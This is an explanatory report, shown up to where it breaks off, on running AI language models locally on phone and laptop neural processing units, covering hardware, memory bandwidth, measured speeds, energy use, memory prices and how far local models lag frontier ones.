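# Running AI models locally on neural processing units: effects on security and on the control of risk

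## What is a neural processing unit, and what does it mean to run a model locally?

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. In a phone or laptop, it is usually part of the main chip, beside the general-purpose processor (CPU) and the graphics processor (GPU). It is used for inference, which means running a trained model to get an output, rather than for training.

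When most people use a chatbot, their prompt goes to a data centre, the model runs there on the provider's servers, and the answer comes back. The provider can therefore see every exchange, block some of them and change the model overnight. A local model runs on a device that the user or the user's organisation holds. The prompt does not have to leave the device, which helps privacy, but the provider can no longer watch for misuse. People often confuse two kinds of local model: small ones that vendors ship to run on the NPU, and larger ones that users download and mostly run on a GPU or a machine with a lot of shared memory. The NPU is very important for the small vendor models but has so far mattered little for the downloaded ones.

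### The arithmetic inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that passes through dozens of layers. Each layer holds a table of weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. If the list going into a layer is x and the table is W, then output number i is the sum of W_ij × x_j over every j, so each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The model also compares tokens with one another and applies simple functions to the numbers between layers, but most of the computation is multiplying tables of numbers.

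A specialised chip can exploit that regularity. A CPU has a few fast cores that can execute almost any sequence of instructions, with large caches (small stores of fast memory on the chip) that suit irregular work. A GPU has many simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. An NPU lacks most of this flexibility. Its matrix unit multiplies blocks of numbers, and works best when the blocks are large, have a fixed shape and contain low-precision numbers.

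In return, the NPU is meant to save power, though it doesn't on every task. Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows* claims that it uses far less than a CPU or GPU for machine learning. But when Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured each processor's energy use in a phone for *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, the NPU used roughly two to four times as much energy per token of the answer as the CPU or GPU. They ran a model of 1.5 billion weights with Qualcomm's own software.

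Chip makers advertise NPUs in TOPS, trillions of arithmetic operations per second. This peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers. On a Xiaomi 15, a phone from 2024, Cai and colleagues measured about 16 TOPS from the NPU's matrix unit with 8-bit integers and about 8 with 16-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations. The phone's GPU reached about 4 at 16 bits and the CPU stayed below 0.4. Some advertised figures are of little use for comparing NPUs because they add several processors together or don't state the precision. Digital Trends' *Intel confirms Razor Lake-AX* reports 180 TOPS of "combined" performance for Intel's current robotics platform, and notes that Intel has given neither the precision nor each processor's share for the 700 TOPS it promises in 2028.

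Even an accurate TOPS figure is a poor guide to how fast a chatbot writes, because writing speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from memory. Inference starts with prefill, in which the processor reads the whole prompt at once and can use each weight it fetches from memory for hundreds of tokens. Prefill speed therefore depends mostly on TOPS. In the second phase, decode, the processor produces the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each token. A model with 3 billion weights needs roughly 6 billion operations per token, so a 40-TOPS chip could produce more than 6,000 tokens a second if computation were the only limit, but no laptop comes near that speed in decode. NPUs tend to be faster than other processors at prefill and slower at decode, as the measurements in the next section show.

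A phone's CPU, GPU and NPU share the same main memory, whereas a desktop graphics card has its own. Sharing memory takes less space and costs less than giving each processor its own, and it lets the processors pass data to one another without copying it between separate banks. But it also means that a model on a phone has to share the same few gigabytes with the operating system and every open app.

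Quantisation shrinks a model to fit in memory by storing its weights in fewer bits. Three billion weights take 12 gigabytes at 32 bits each, 6 at 16 bits and 1.5 at 4 bits. Many NPUs support only low-bit integer arithmetic, according to Microsoft's guidance for developers, so a developer has to quantise a model before running it on them.

Later sections use three more terms. An inference runtime is the software that loads a model file and runs it on a processor, such as the well-known open-source project llama.cpp. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the operating system, whose code and data other software cannot read or change. Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it. A device maker can use TEEs and attestation to protect a model or to prove that it is the right one, as discussed in the section on employers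 and device makers.

### From the first phone NPUs to the 40-TOPS laptop

According to Android Authority's *It's been 8 years of phone AI chips*, the first phone processor with an NPU was Huawei's Kirin 970, used in its 2017 Mate 10 phone, although makers of imaging chips had tried similar ideas before. Apple introduced its Neural Engine the same year, in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, and brought it to Mac computers with the M1 chip in 2020. These early NPUs did narrow jobs such as recognising a face or cleaning up a photograph. Microsoft came to the idea through a conference-room camera, the Surface Hub 2 Smart Camera, which used its own dedicated processor to reframe video.

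Since 2024, Microsoft has called a Windows machine a Copilot+ PC only if its NPU reaches 40 TOPS. Digital Trends gives 16 gigabytes of memory as a further minimum. Microsoft calls a machine with a slower NPU an AI PC. The name "Copilot+ PC" can mislead, because the Copilot chatbot doesn't need this hardware. It works over the internet, including on an ordinary Windows 11 computer.

Forty TOPS is now modest for a new laptop. Digital Trends' *MediaTek announces its Qualcomm X Plus rival with 55 TOPS* lists about 48 TOPS for Intel's Core Ultra 200V series, 55 for MediaTek's new chip for Google's laptops, and up to 80 for Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Plus. FutureFive's *AMD pitches AI laptops with dedicated processing power* (2026) reports that AMD claims up to 60 for its latest Ryzen AI processors. These are all the makers' own peak figures. Phone chips have improved too, and Qualcomm's two newest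 are its most powerful to date (Killian, *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 Hits 5GHz With Neural Fusion Gaming*, September 2026).

The number of people who own such a device depends on the definition. Essentially every current smartphone chip includes some kind of NPU. Market researchers track a narrower class, phones that can run generative AI, which is limited more by memory than by the NPU. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) forecasts that these phones will rise from 36% of shipments in 2025 to 45% in 2026 and 52% in 2027. The 2026 share would be about 490 million of 1.08 billion phones shipped. These phones stay above $400 wholesale because model weights need extra memory. An earlier release, Counterpoint Research's *Global GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million*, projected that cumulative shipments since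 late 2023 would pass one billion by the third quarter of 2026.

Gartner (2025) put AI PCs at 15.6% of the PC market in 2024 and 31% in 2025, and forecast about 55%, or 143 million machines, for 2026. Intel expects a similar share, roughly 130 million of 260 million PCs, according to TechRadar's *Your next device will be an AI PC* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *AI Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026* gives about 59%, but it uses its own category, so the percentages are not quite comparable.

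These forecasts may be too high. Gartner (2024) had predicted 43% for 2025 a year before it published its 31% figure. PC shipments have also fallen since, dropping 4.9% to 68.2 million in the second quarter of 2026 after nine quarters of growth. IT-Online's *PC shipments tank as memory crunch bites* (2026) cites IDC analysts who do not expect the memory shortage to ease until early 2028.

People who own the chip do not necessarily use it. The president of Intel's Japanese business told reporters that people buy AI PCs for speed and battery life, not yet for the AI functions. Counterpoint Research also sees a gap between the number of phones that can run generative AI and the number regularly used for it. Shipment figures are therefore a fair guide to how many devices could run a local model in a year or two, but not to how many do so today.

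### Three routes onto a device

A vendor can supply the model on a device, an app can include it, or the user can download it. How the model gets there determines who chooses it, who can update it, and who can see it running.

Most people will encounter a local model because the maker of their device, operating system or browser installed it. For example, the Settings app on Copilot+ PCs includes an agent. If a user types that the mouse pointer is too small, the agent suggests the setting to change. Microsoft picks the model and can replace it in a new release of Windows. Users can mostly just switch features on or off. Recall, for instance, which keeps a searchable visual record of what has been on the screen, is off until the user opts in. Google does much the same with Gemini Nano on its Pixel phones and with the model in its Chrome browser, whose security is covered in the section on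 attacks.

Running a model on the NPU does not in itself send data off the device, so the vendor learns only what its software is designed to report back. Many features, however, also use the cloud. Microsoft describes the NPU as working with larger cloud models when there is a connection, and the cloud provider can see whatever is sent to those models, as it can with any other request. A user cannot always tell whether the local model or the cloud model produced a response.

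An app can also include its own model, either in the installer or as a download on first use. Topaz Photo AI, which sharpens photographs and removes noise from them, is one of the apps AMD recommends for its NPU laptops. The app's developer chooses the model and changes it through app updates. The developer can also record the model's inputs and outputs if the app has code to do so and the user has an internet connection. Windows provides much less information. Its Task Manager shows how busy the NPU is, and its tracing tools list which processes are using it. An administrator could use these tools to learn that a photo editor ran a model at a particular time, but not what was in the photograph.

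Some apps don't include their own model and use the vendor's instead. Android developers can use Gemini Nano through ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made AI functions, and Microsoft offers similar interfaces on Windows. Users may not know that Google or Microsoft is involved, but those companies still choose and update the model.

The remaining route is to use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and it needs no vendor's consent. A user can download the 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, open it in a runtime such as llama.cpp and start typing. Cai and colleagues ran this model and four others on phones in airplane mode, so no outside party could have seen the prompts or responses. The user chooses the model and can retrain it on other data. Its publisher can release a better version but cannot fix or withdraw the copy already on the phone. Only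 the user and anyone else who controls the device can see what the model does.

### Who can program the NPU

In principle, any of these models could run on any of the processors. In practice, each route is associated with a type of chip, because programmers can use CPUs with ordinary tools and GPUs with widely supported ones, while many NPUs can be used only through their manufacturer's software.

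The recommended way to run a model on an NPU in Windows is through Windows ML, a component that detects the hardware and loads the matching "execution provider", software that translates the model for one maker's chip. The provider is QNN for Qualcomm's NPUs and OpenVINO for Intel's. Providers come with Windows or through Windows Update, so Microsoft and the chip maker each control part of the software between the app and the chip. If the provider is missing or fails, Windows ML uses the GPU or CPU instead, and the app keeps running, though perhaps more slowly.

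The software for using NPUs is messier on phones. Android Authority reports that Samsung withdrew its Neural SDK and that Google deprecated NNAPI, the interface meant to cover every Android NPU. Google's kit for programming its own Tensor chip directly was still experimental in January 2026. On Apple's computers, developers usually reach the Neural Engine through Core ML, Apple's own framework. MLX, another Apple framework that people use to run downloaded models, uses the CPU and GPU but not the Neural Engine.

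The choice of toolkit matters, as a comparison of five phone runtimes by Cai and colleagues shows. One runtime had no NPU support, and three relied on Qualcomm's closed-source routines. The fifth, llama.cpp, had its own open-source routines for the NPU, but they used only the chip's vector unit, not its far more powerful matrix unit. On the same phone and model, llama.cpp took more than ten times as long as GENIE, Qualcomm's runtime, to process prompts. With two of the five models, its NPU output was numerically broken, although the same files ran properly on the CPU and GPU.

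The same experiments suggest that chip makers do not decide which models people may run. Qualcomm's runtime accepted Llama and Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, though neither is a Qualcomm product. A user without a working toolkit can also run the same model on the CPU, which usually generated answers faster than the NPU on these phones. A vendor that controls the toolkit can therefore affect the speed and convenience of running a model locally, but cannot prevent it. For the same reason, a government or company could not stop people from running local models by restricting NPU software.

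Phone apps may come to depend less on NPUs for AI work. Google's LiteRT, a runtime from 2024, lets developers use the CPU, the GPU and the NPUs of Qualcomm and MediaTek through one interface. Arm, whose designs underlie most phone processors, has added matrix instructions to its newest CPUs that make some AI work up to four times faster without a special toolkit. Android Authority expects CPUs and GPUs to keep doing much of the work for most third-party apps.

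## How large a model can a phone or laptop run, and how fast?

A device's memory limits how large a model it can run. Its published specifications are also enough to estimate how fast the model will read a prompt and write an answer, and these estimates account for much of what researchers have measured on real phones.

### The two speed limits

Prefill takes two operations per weight for each token of the prompt, so the total is about

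2 × number of weights × number of prompt tokens.

A model with 3 billion weights needs about 6 trillion operations to process a prompt of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Cai and colleagues measured 8 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the Xiaomi 15's NPU, and at that speed the prompt takes at least three-quarters of a second. Long prompts take more work per token, because the model also compares the tokens with one another, and that work grows with the square of the prompt's length.

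Decode speed, in tokens per second, is at most

memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

The 3-billion-weight model at 4 bits requires reading 1.5 gigabytes per token. The Xiaomi 15's NPU read main memory directly at 39.7 gigabytes per second (GB/s), which allows about 26 tokens a second. The phone's CPU and GPU read the same memory at 57 to 60 GB/s, enough for 38 to 40 tokens a second.

A skilled programmer could get more than 26 tokens a second from the NPU by using the chip's second path, which copies data in bulk at 74 GB/s into a small, fast memory beside the matrix unit. If the NPU fetches the next block while it works on the current one, the limit rises to about 49 tokens a second. But the programmer has to schedule every copy, and the path reaches full speed only with blocks larger than a megabyte.

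The real limit is a little lower for two reasons. First, a "4-bit" file usually holds more than 4 bits per weight. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a common format that takes 4.5, because each small group of weights also needs a scale factor. Second, the processor must also read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens and grows as the conversation goes on.

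Faster arithmetic does not speed up decode once memory is the bottleneck. Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, simulated a data-centre accelerator at clock speeds from 200 to 1,400 MHz. Prefill became faster as the clock rose, but decode stopped improving above about 400 MHz, and arithmetic took up less than a fifth of decode time. The same reasoning applies to a phone, though it has far less bandwidth than the simulated chip.

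### From 3 billion weights to 70 billion

Peak bandwidth is the width of the connection to memory multiplied by its transfer rate. A laptop with a 128-bit connection and 8,533 million transfers a second gets 136 GB/s, and a machine with a connection four times as wide gets 546 GB/s at the same rate. The table applies the two formulas to three models with 4-bit weights, ignoring the cache and the scale factors.

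| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Operations for 1,000 prompt tokens | Decode limit at 39.7 GB/s | At 136 GB/s | At 546 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 6 trillion | 26 tokens/s | 91 tokens/s | 364 tokens/s |
| 70 billion weights | 35 GB | 35 GB | 140 trillion | 1.1 tokens/s | 3.9 tokens/s | 16 tokens/s |
| Mixture of experts, 35 billion stored, 3 billion used per token | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 6 trillion | 26 tokens/s | 91 tokens/s | 364 tokens/s |

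The 70-billion-weight model does not fit on a 16-gigabyte phone or laptop. With enough memory, the 136 GB/s laptop could hold it but would write fewer than four tokens, or about three words, a second. Arithmetic is a smaller problem, since a 40-TOPS NPU working at its peak would process the 1,000-token prompt in 3.5 seconds.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. During decode the processor reads only those few, so the model in the last row can generate text as fast as a 3-billion-weight model. All 35 billion weights still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

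*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models on the CPU of a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion weights, had the second-highest writing speed and the second-lowest energy use. It did better on both than an ordinary model with 1.5 billion weights, but took more memory than a model with 3 billion. A mixture of experts therefore suits a device with plenty of memory but little memory bandwidth, and is a poor fit for a cheap phone.

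### Measured speeds on four phones

Cai and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University, tested four phones in more than 400 configurations. Each phone had 16 gigabytes of memory and a Qualcomm chip from 2023 to 2025. The table gives their results for the OnePlus 15 with 4-bit weights, in tokens per second. The prompts and answers were 256 tokens long. The CPU and GPU figures come from llama.cpp, and the NPU figures come from Qualcomm's GENIE.

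| Model | Prefill, CPU | Prefill, GPU | Prefill, NPU | Decode, CPU | Decode, GPU | Decode, NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288 | 987 | 2,316 | 72.2 | 64.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 300 | 755 | 1,464 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 110 | 358 | 815 | 30.5 | 25.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59 | 172 | 1,411 (quantised activations) | 14.3 | 12.2 | 16.8 (quantised activations) |

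With the three smaller models, the NPU processed prompts five to eight times as fast as the CPU but generated answers at about 40% of the CPU's speed. Even 12 tokens a second is faster than most people read, so the slower generation may not bother someone who is chatting. It matters more when another program needs the output before it can continue.

The bandwidth limit explains only part of the NPU's poor showing. On the Xiaomi 15, it wrote 10.8 tokens a second with Llama 3.2 3B, well short of the 26 that its direct path allows, while the CPU reached 27.1 of a possible 38 to 40. Cai and colleagues traced the loss to several causes:

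- The small multiplications that compare a new token with the earlier ones took roughly 10 to 13 times as long on the NPU as on the CPU.
- Decode involves about 533 operations per token. If the CPU hands them over one at a time, at 20 to 30 microseconds per round trip, the handovers alone take 11 to 16 milliseconds per token.
- NPU programs have a fixed shape, so a developer usually prepares one for the longest conversation the app allows, and every token then bears that cost. Raising the maximum from 16 to 4,096 tokens slowed Llama 3.2 1B from 61.6 to 47.0 tokens a second.

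Better software could reduce all three, so the NPU's decode speeds may well improve on existing phones. Software already makes a large difference in prefill, as the tenfold gap between GENIE and llama.cpp showed. Alibaba's MNN runtime fell between them. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on the OnePlus 15's NPU, it processed 701 prompt tokens a second, about half GENIE's speed, because it ran part of each layer on the CPU and lost time moving data between the CPU and NPU. The tests covered only Qualcomm chips. Cai and colleagues expect other makers' NPUs to lead in prefill too, but say that the decode ranking on those chips needs to be measured separately.

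The 7-billion-weight model is an exception in the table because GENIE also quantised its activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. This lets the NPU do more of the arithmetic in integers. Quantising activations made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B between 2.2 and 2.6 times as fast and cut the energy per token by more than half.

The speed comes with some loss of accuracy. GENIE sets one scale in advance for a whole table of activations, which can hold 262,144 numbers, so one extreme value makes all the others less precise. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 4.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and by 20.7% for the 1B version.

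Perplexity can understate the damage. Hao and colleagues compared two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B, both with 16-bit activations. One used the coarse scales that Qualcomm's toolkit supports for weights, and the other gave each small group of weights its own scale. The coarse version's perplexity was about 50% worse, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32.6% to 3.4%. A speed record on an NPU therefore means little unless the tester also reports how well that exact version answers questions. (Quantisation can affect a model's safety training too, a matter for the section on attacks.)

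### Using idle capacity to write several answers

Qualcomm's matrix unit works on blocks of 32 by 32 numbers. Decode processes one new token at a time, which fills one row and leaves the other 31 without useful work. Hao and colleagues filled those rows with other attempts at the same question. The NPU reads each weight once and uses it for every attempt, so eight answers take much less than eight times as long as one. A second model then scores the attempts and picks the best.

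With this method, Qwen2.5 1.5B (1.5 billion weights) beat a single answer from the 3B version on two sets of mathematics problems, and the 3B version beat a single answer from the 7B version. Writing eight answers at once with the 1.5B model took less energy than writing one with the 3B model, for about the same accuracy. The phone's total power stayed within 5 watts. The GPU was faster for a single answer, but the NPU overtook it as the number of parallel answers grew.

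The gain is probably smaller in everyday use. The comparison counts the time taken to write the answers, but not the time and memory used by the model that scores them, which has 1.5 billion weights. The method also depends on accurate scoring, which is easier for mathematics than for something like advice about a difficult letter, although Hao and colleagues cite studies that extend the method to other kinds of reasoning.

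Their work also bears on who controls the chip, because Qualcomm does not publish the instructions for its matrix unit. The team worked them out from the company's compiled libraries and released its own code. The NPU in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, a chip for high-end phones, could address only 2 gigabytes at a time, so their system could not load a 3-billion-weight model on it, however much memory the phone had. Splitting the model over several NPU sessions might help.

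### Battery and heat

The NPU uses less energy than the CPU to process a prompt but, with most of the tested software, more to generate the answer. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on the OnePlus 15, Cai and colleagues measured 0.0056 joules per prompt token on the NPU with GENIE and 0.015 on the CPU with llama.cpp. Each token of the answer took 0.32 joules on the NPU and 0.097 on the CPU. At those rates, a 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token answer would take about 70 joules on the NPU and 34 on the CPU. Processing the prompt on the NPU and generating the answer on the CPU would take about 25 joules, plus the energy needed to move the work between them. Current runtimes usually keep the whole job on one processor.

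Some of this waste comes from default settings. Cai and colleagues estimate that changing how the CPU waits for the NPU, how soon the NPU goes to sleep and how fast the CPU runs would cut the NPU's energy use by about 53% but make answers about 14% slower. *EnerInfer* (2026) reports that lower clock speeds for the NPU and memory reduced their combined power by 44% while the model generated more than 10 tokens a second. Quantised activations also helped a runtime called MLLM cut the NPU's energy use to 0.087 joules per answer token for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the lowest figure for that model on that phone, though text prediction was clearly worse.

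A longer session uses a noticeable part of the battery. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *MNN-AECS*, ran 20 conversations with Qwen2.5 1.5B on the CPUs of three phones. In less than 15 minutes, the conversations used 6% of the battery on a Xiaomi 15 Pro, 16% on a Huawei Mate 40 Pro and 25% on an iPhone 12. The phones drew 8 to 10 watts, and processor temperatures could reach 80°C. On the Xiaomi, writing the answers took 16 to 26 times as much energy as reading the prompts, partly because the answers were about three and a half times as long.

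Larger models use more energy. Ehsani and colleagues measured about 50 joules when a model with 0.5 billion weights wrote a short summary, and over 300 joules when a model with 9 billion weights did. Every model ran on their flagship phone without exhausting its memory, but those with 8 and 9 billion weights took well over 10 seconds to write at most 100 tokens. The researchers put the practical limit for interactive use at about 3 billion weights. In early trials on cheaper phones, the models did not run reliably. A more elaborate 4-bit format saved memory but not energy, because the CPU had to do extra work to unpack the weights.

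Most of these tests were run under conditions that keep the phone cool and fast. Cai and colleagues started each run with a cool battery and the screen off, and Ehsani and colleagues waited 200 seconds between runs. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) reports tests with only one second between runs. A Galaxy S24 Ultra lowered its GPU's clock speed and lost 15% of its throughput by the eighth run, even with settings chosen to keep it cool. An iPhone went abruptly from its normal state to "Hot" and slowed down much more. An assistant that calls the model more often than once every several minutes would run at the slower speed.

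### What a query costs

The electricity costs almost nothing. The conversations that Huang and colleagues ran used about 300 to 520 joules each. At an assumed 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour, one dollar would pay for 34,000 to 60,000 of them, ignoring charger losses. On the same assumptions, a million answer tokens from Qwen2.5 1.5B on the OnePlus 15 would cost about half a cent on the CPU and just under two cents on the NPU with GENIE.

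Cloud prices vary widely with the model. If a provider charged 10 cents for a million answer tokens, the local model would be 5 to 20 times cheaper to run. But the provider's price also covers its hardware and staff, and its model may be much better. Downloading generated text also usually took less of the device's battery energy than generating it locally in a comparison by Nguyen and others, which Ehsani and colleagues cite.

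These figures matter for control because speed is the only limit on how many queries someone can make to a local model on a plugged-in laptop. A cloud provider can discourage heavy use by charging for it, but each additional local query costs the user almost nothing.

### Memory prices in 2026

Hardware is the most expensive part of running a model locally, and rising memory prices have made it more expensive. According to ETN's *DRAM-muistien kallistuminen uhkaa tekoälyä älypuhelimissa*, the market researcher TrendForce expected contract prices for the newest type of phone memory to rise by 78 to 83% in the second quarter of 2026. Manufacturers have moved production towards memory for AI data centres, which earns them more.

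By the third quarter, worldwide revenue from DRAM, the type of chip used as main memory, was 369% higher than a year earlier. TechRadar's headline, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, makes this revenue figure sound like a price rise. Shipments grew by about 4%, so average revenue per unit rose to roughly four and a half times its level a year earlier. That average includes costly data-centre memory, so it does not show what a phone maker pays.

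Buyers face higher prices and get less memory. The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs* reports a Gartner estimate that PCs would cost 17% more and smartphones 13% more in 2026 than in 2025. Google raised the price of its Pixel 11 phones and cut the base memory of the Pro models from 16 to 12 gigabytes, according to IT-Online's *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (2026). ETN expects mid-range phones to settle at 8 gigabytes and many of the cheapest at 4, with an average of about 8.5 across all phones. A model with 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each would take up over 40% of that average, not counting the cache, operating system or apps.

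Memory prices are projected to keep rising through 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*), and IT-Online reports that Samsung expects tight supply through 2028. So for the next few years, the models on ordinary phones will probably improve more through better training and quantisation than through size.

### Why the largest local models run on GPUs

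The memory on a desktop graphics card is fast but often too small. A card with 24 gigabytes could hold the 17.5-gigabyte mixture-of-experts model from the earlier example. The 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 gigabytes, so 11 of them would have to go in the computer's main memory. If the computer reads main memory at 100 GB/s, reading those 11 gigabytes takes 0.11 seconds per token, which limits the model to about nine tokens a second however fast the card is.

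A machine with a large, high-bandwidth shared memory avoids this split. With 64 GB of memory and 546 GB/s of bandwidth, it could hold the whole 70-billion-weight model and generate up to 16 tokens a second. Such a machine may also contain an NPU, but an NPU adds no memory bandwidth, and people who download models usually have better software for the GPU. For running the largest open-weight models, memory capacity and bandwidth therefore matter much more than the NPU's TOPS figure.

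The NPU is more useful for small models that run often, because they fit in memory and can keep fixed tensor shapes, and running them there leaves the CPU and GPU free for other apps. The energy measurements support this only where the software suits the chip. The NPU's clearest advantage is with long inputs and short outputs, such as summarising an email thread or finding a date in a contract. At the speeds measured on the OnePlus 15, Llama 3.2 3B would process a 4,000-token document in about 5 seconds on the NPU, 11 on the GPU and 36 on the CPU.

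## How capable are the models that fit on a device?

Size alone is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers get much more out of the same number of weights than they did two years ago. A better measure is the lag between an ability's first appearance in frontier models, the best models anywhere, and its arrival on hardware that a person can buy. Most frontier developers keep their models' weights private. The lag is roughly six months to a little over a year for a good gaming GPU. It may be nearer two years for a phone, though the evidence for phones is thinner.

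### The lag on one gaming GPU

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Its researchers first calculated the largest model that fits in the card's 32 gigabytes. They allowed 0.54 bytes per weight, about 6.6 gigabytes for the key-value cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 gigabytes for other software, which leaves room for about 40 billion weights. They then collected the scores of the best open-weight models under that limit. They fitted one straight line to the top scores over time and another to the scores of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

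| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. By then the best models had reached 87%.

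Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, since it is harder to tune a model for whatever users type. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, also fits it. Open models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, which can end up in a model's training data, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag of six or seven months in the table is therefore probably an underestimate.

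However, a year's lag may matter little in casual conversation. On LM Arena's scale, a model that leads another by D points should win a vote with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). The frontier gained about 80 points a year, so a model one year behind would win about 39% of votes against a frontier model.

These data end in August 2025, and some of the assumptions favour the GPU. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens, which would expand the cache to about 15 gigabytes and leave room for only about 25 billion weights. However, Epoch AI excluded models that also need some of the computer's main memory, some of which are better but slower.

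### Open-weight models of any size

The lag is shorter for people with enough memory to run open-weight models of any size. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

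The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so the size of the gap in months depends partly on how it is measured. The uncertainty about any one model's score is also larger than the gap. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159.

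Few people could run such models at home. The strongest ones typically have several hundred billion weights or more, and 500 billion weights take up 250 gigabytes at 4 bits each. So the four-month figure matters mostly for organisations that can buy or rent servers. The gaming-GPU estimate is a better guide to what an individual can run.

### Two years of models on one laptop

A very expensive laptop falls between these cases. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, follows the top MacBook Pro, whose maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from 2024 to 2026. For each of five dates, the author chose a leading open-weight model that fitted in memory and generated at least 5 tokens a second. The scores come from version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

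| Date | Model | Weights | Used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | All | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | All | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | All | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 47 |

The March 2025 entry looks like a mistake. The author meant to pick the best model each time, and Qwen 2.5 72B still ran on the laptop and scored higher than the model listed.

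Memory bandwidth grew by only about 50% over the period, so most of the progress came from the models. The jump in 2025 came with gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. It generated 40 to 60 tokens a second on a 2024 MacBook Pro, compared with 8 to 12 for an ordinary 70-billion-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Flash fits only because a volunteer stored most of its experts at about 2 bits per weight, reducing the model to 81 gigabytes.

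Qwen3.6 27B, another model in the article, matters more for most people because it would fit on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and scored 46, one point less than DeepSeek's model.

All these scores come from full-precision versions running on servers. The author estimates that 4-bit copies lose 1 to 3 points and that the 2-bit DeepSeek copy loses slightly more. The laptop also runs 30 to 50% slower once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens.

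### Why doubling a score does not double ability

The laptop article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. The comparison doesn't work because Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, while an index score depends on which tests its makers choose, how they weight them and what they count as zero. A doubled score therefore doesn't mean twice as much intelligence.

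Artificial Analysis rebased its index twice during the two years. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, which used an older version of the index, gpt-oss-20B scored 49, while the larger gpt-oss-120B scores 33 on version 4.0. On Epoch AI's own index, GPT-4 scored 122 and GPT-5.5 scored 158, a rise of only 30% over nearly three years of rapid progress. The same progress can look like a near-quintupling or a modest increase, depending on the scale.

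The practical value of a better score also depends on the task. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of such jobs. At 95% it will finish 36%, and at 99%, 82%. This is only a rough illustration, because real models can notice and correct some mistakes, but a small gain in accuracy that hardly matters for a single question can make a long task feasible. Measuring the gap between models as a lag in months avoids some of these problems, because the lag depends only on when another model reached the same score.

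### What share of questions can a local model answer?

Many requests to chatbots are easier than the questions in these benchmarks. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions. Half were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and about 38,500 came from two standard exams. The researchers counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion weights per token.

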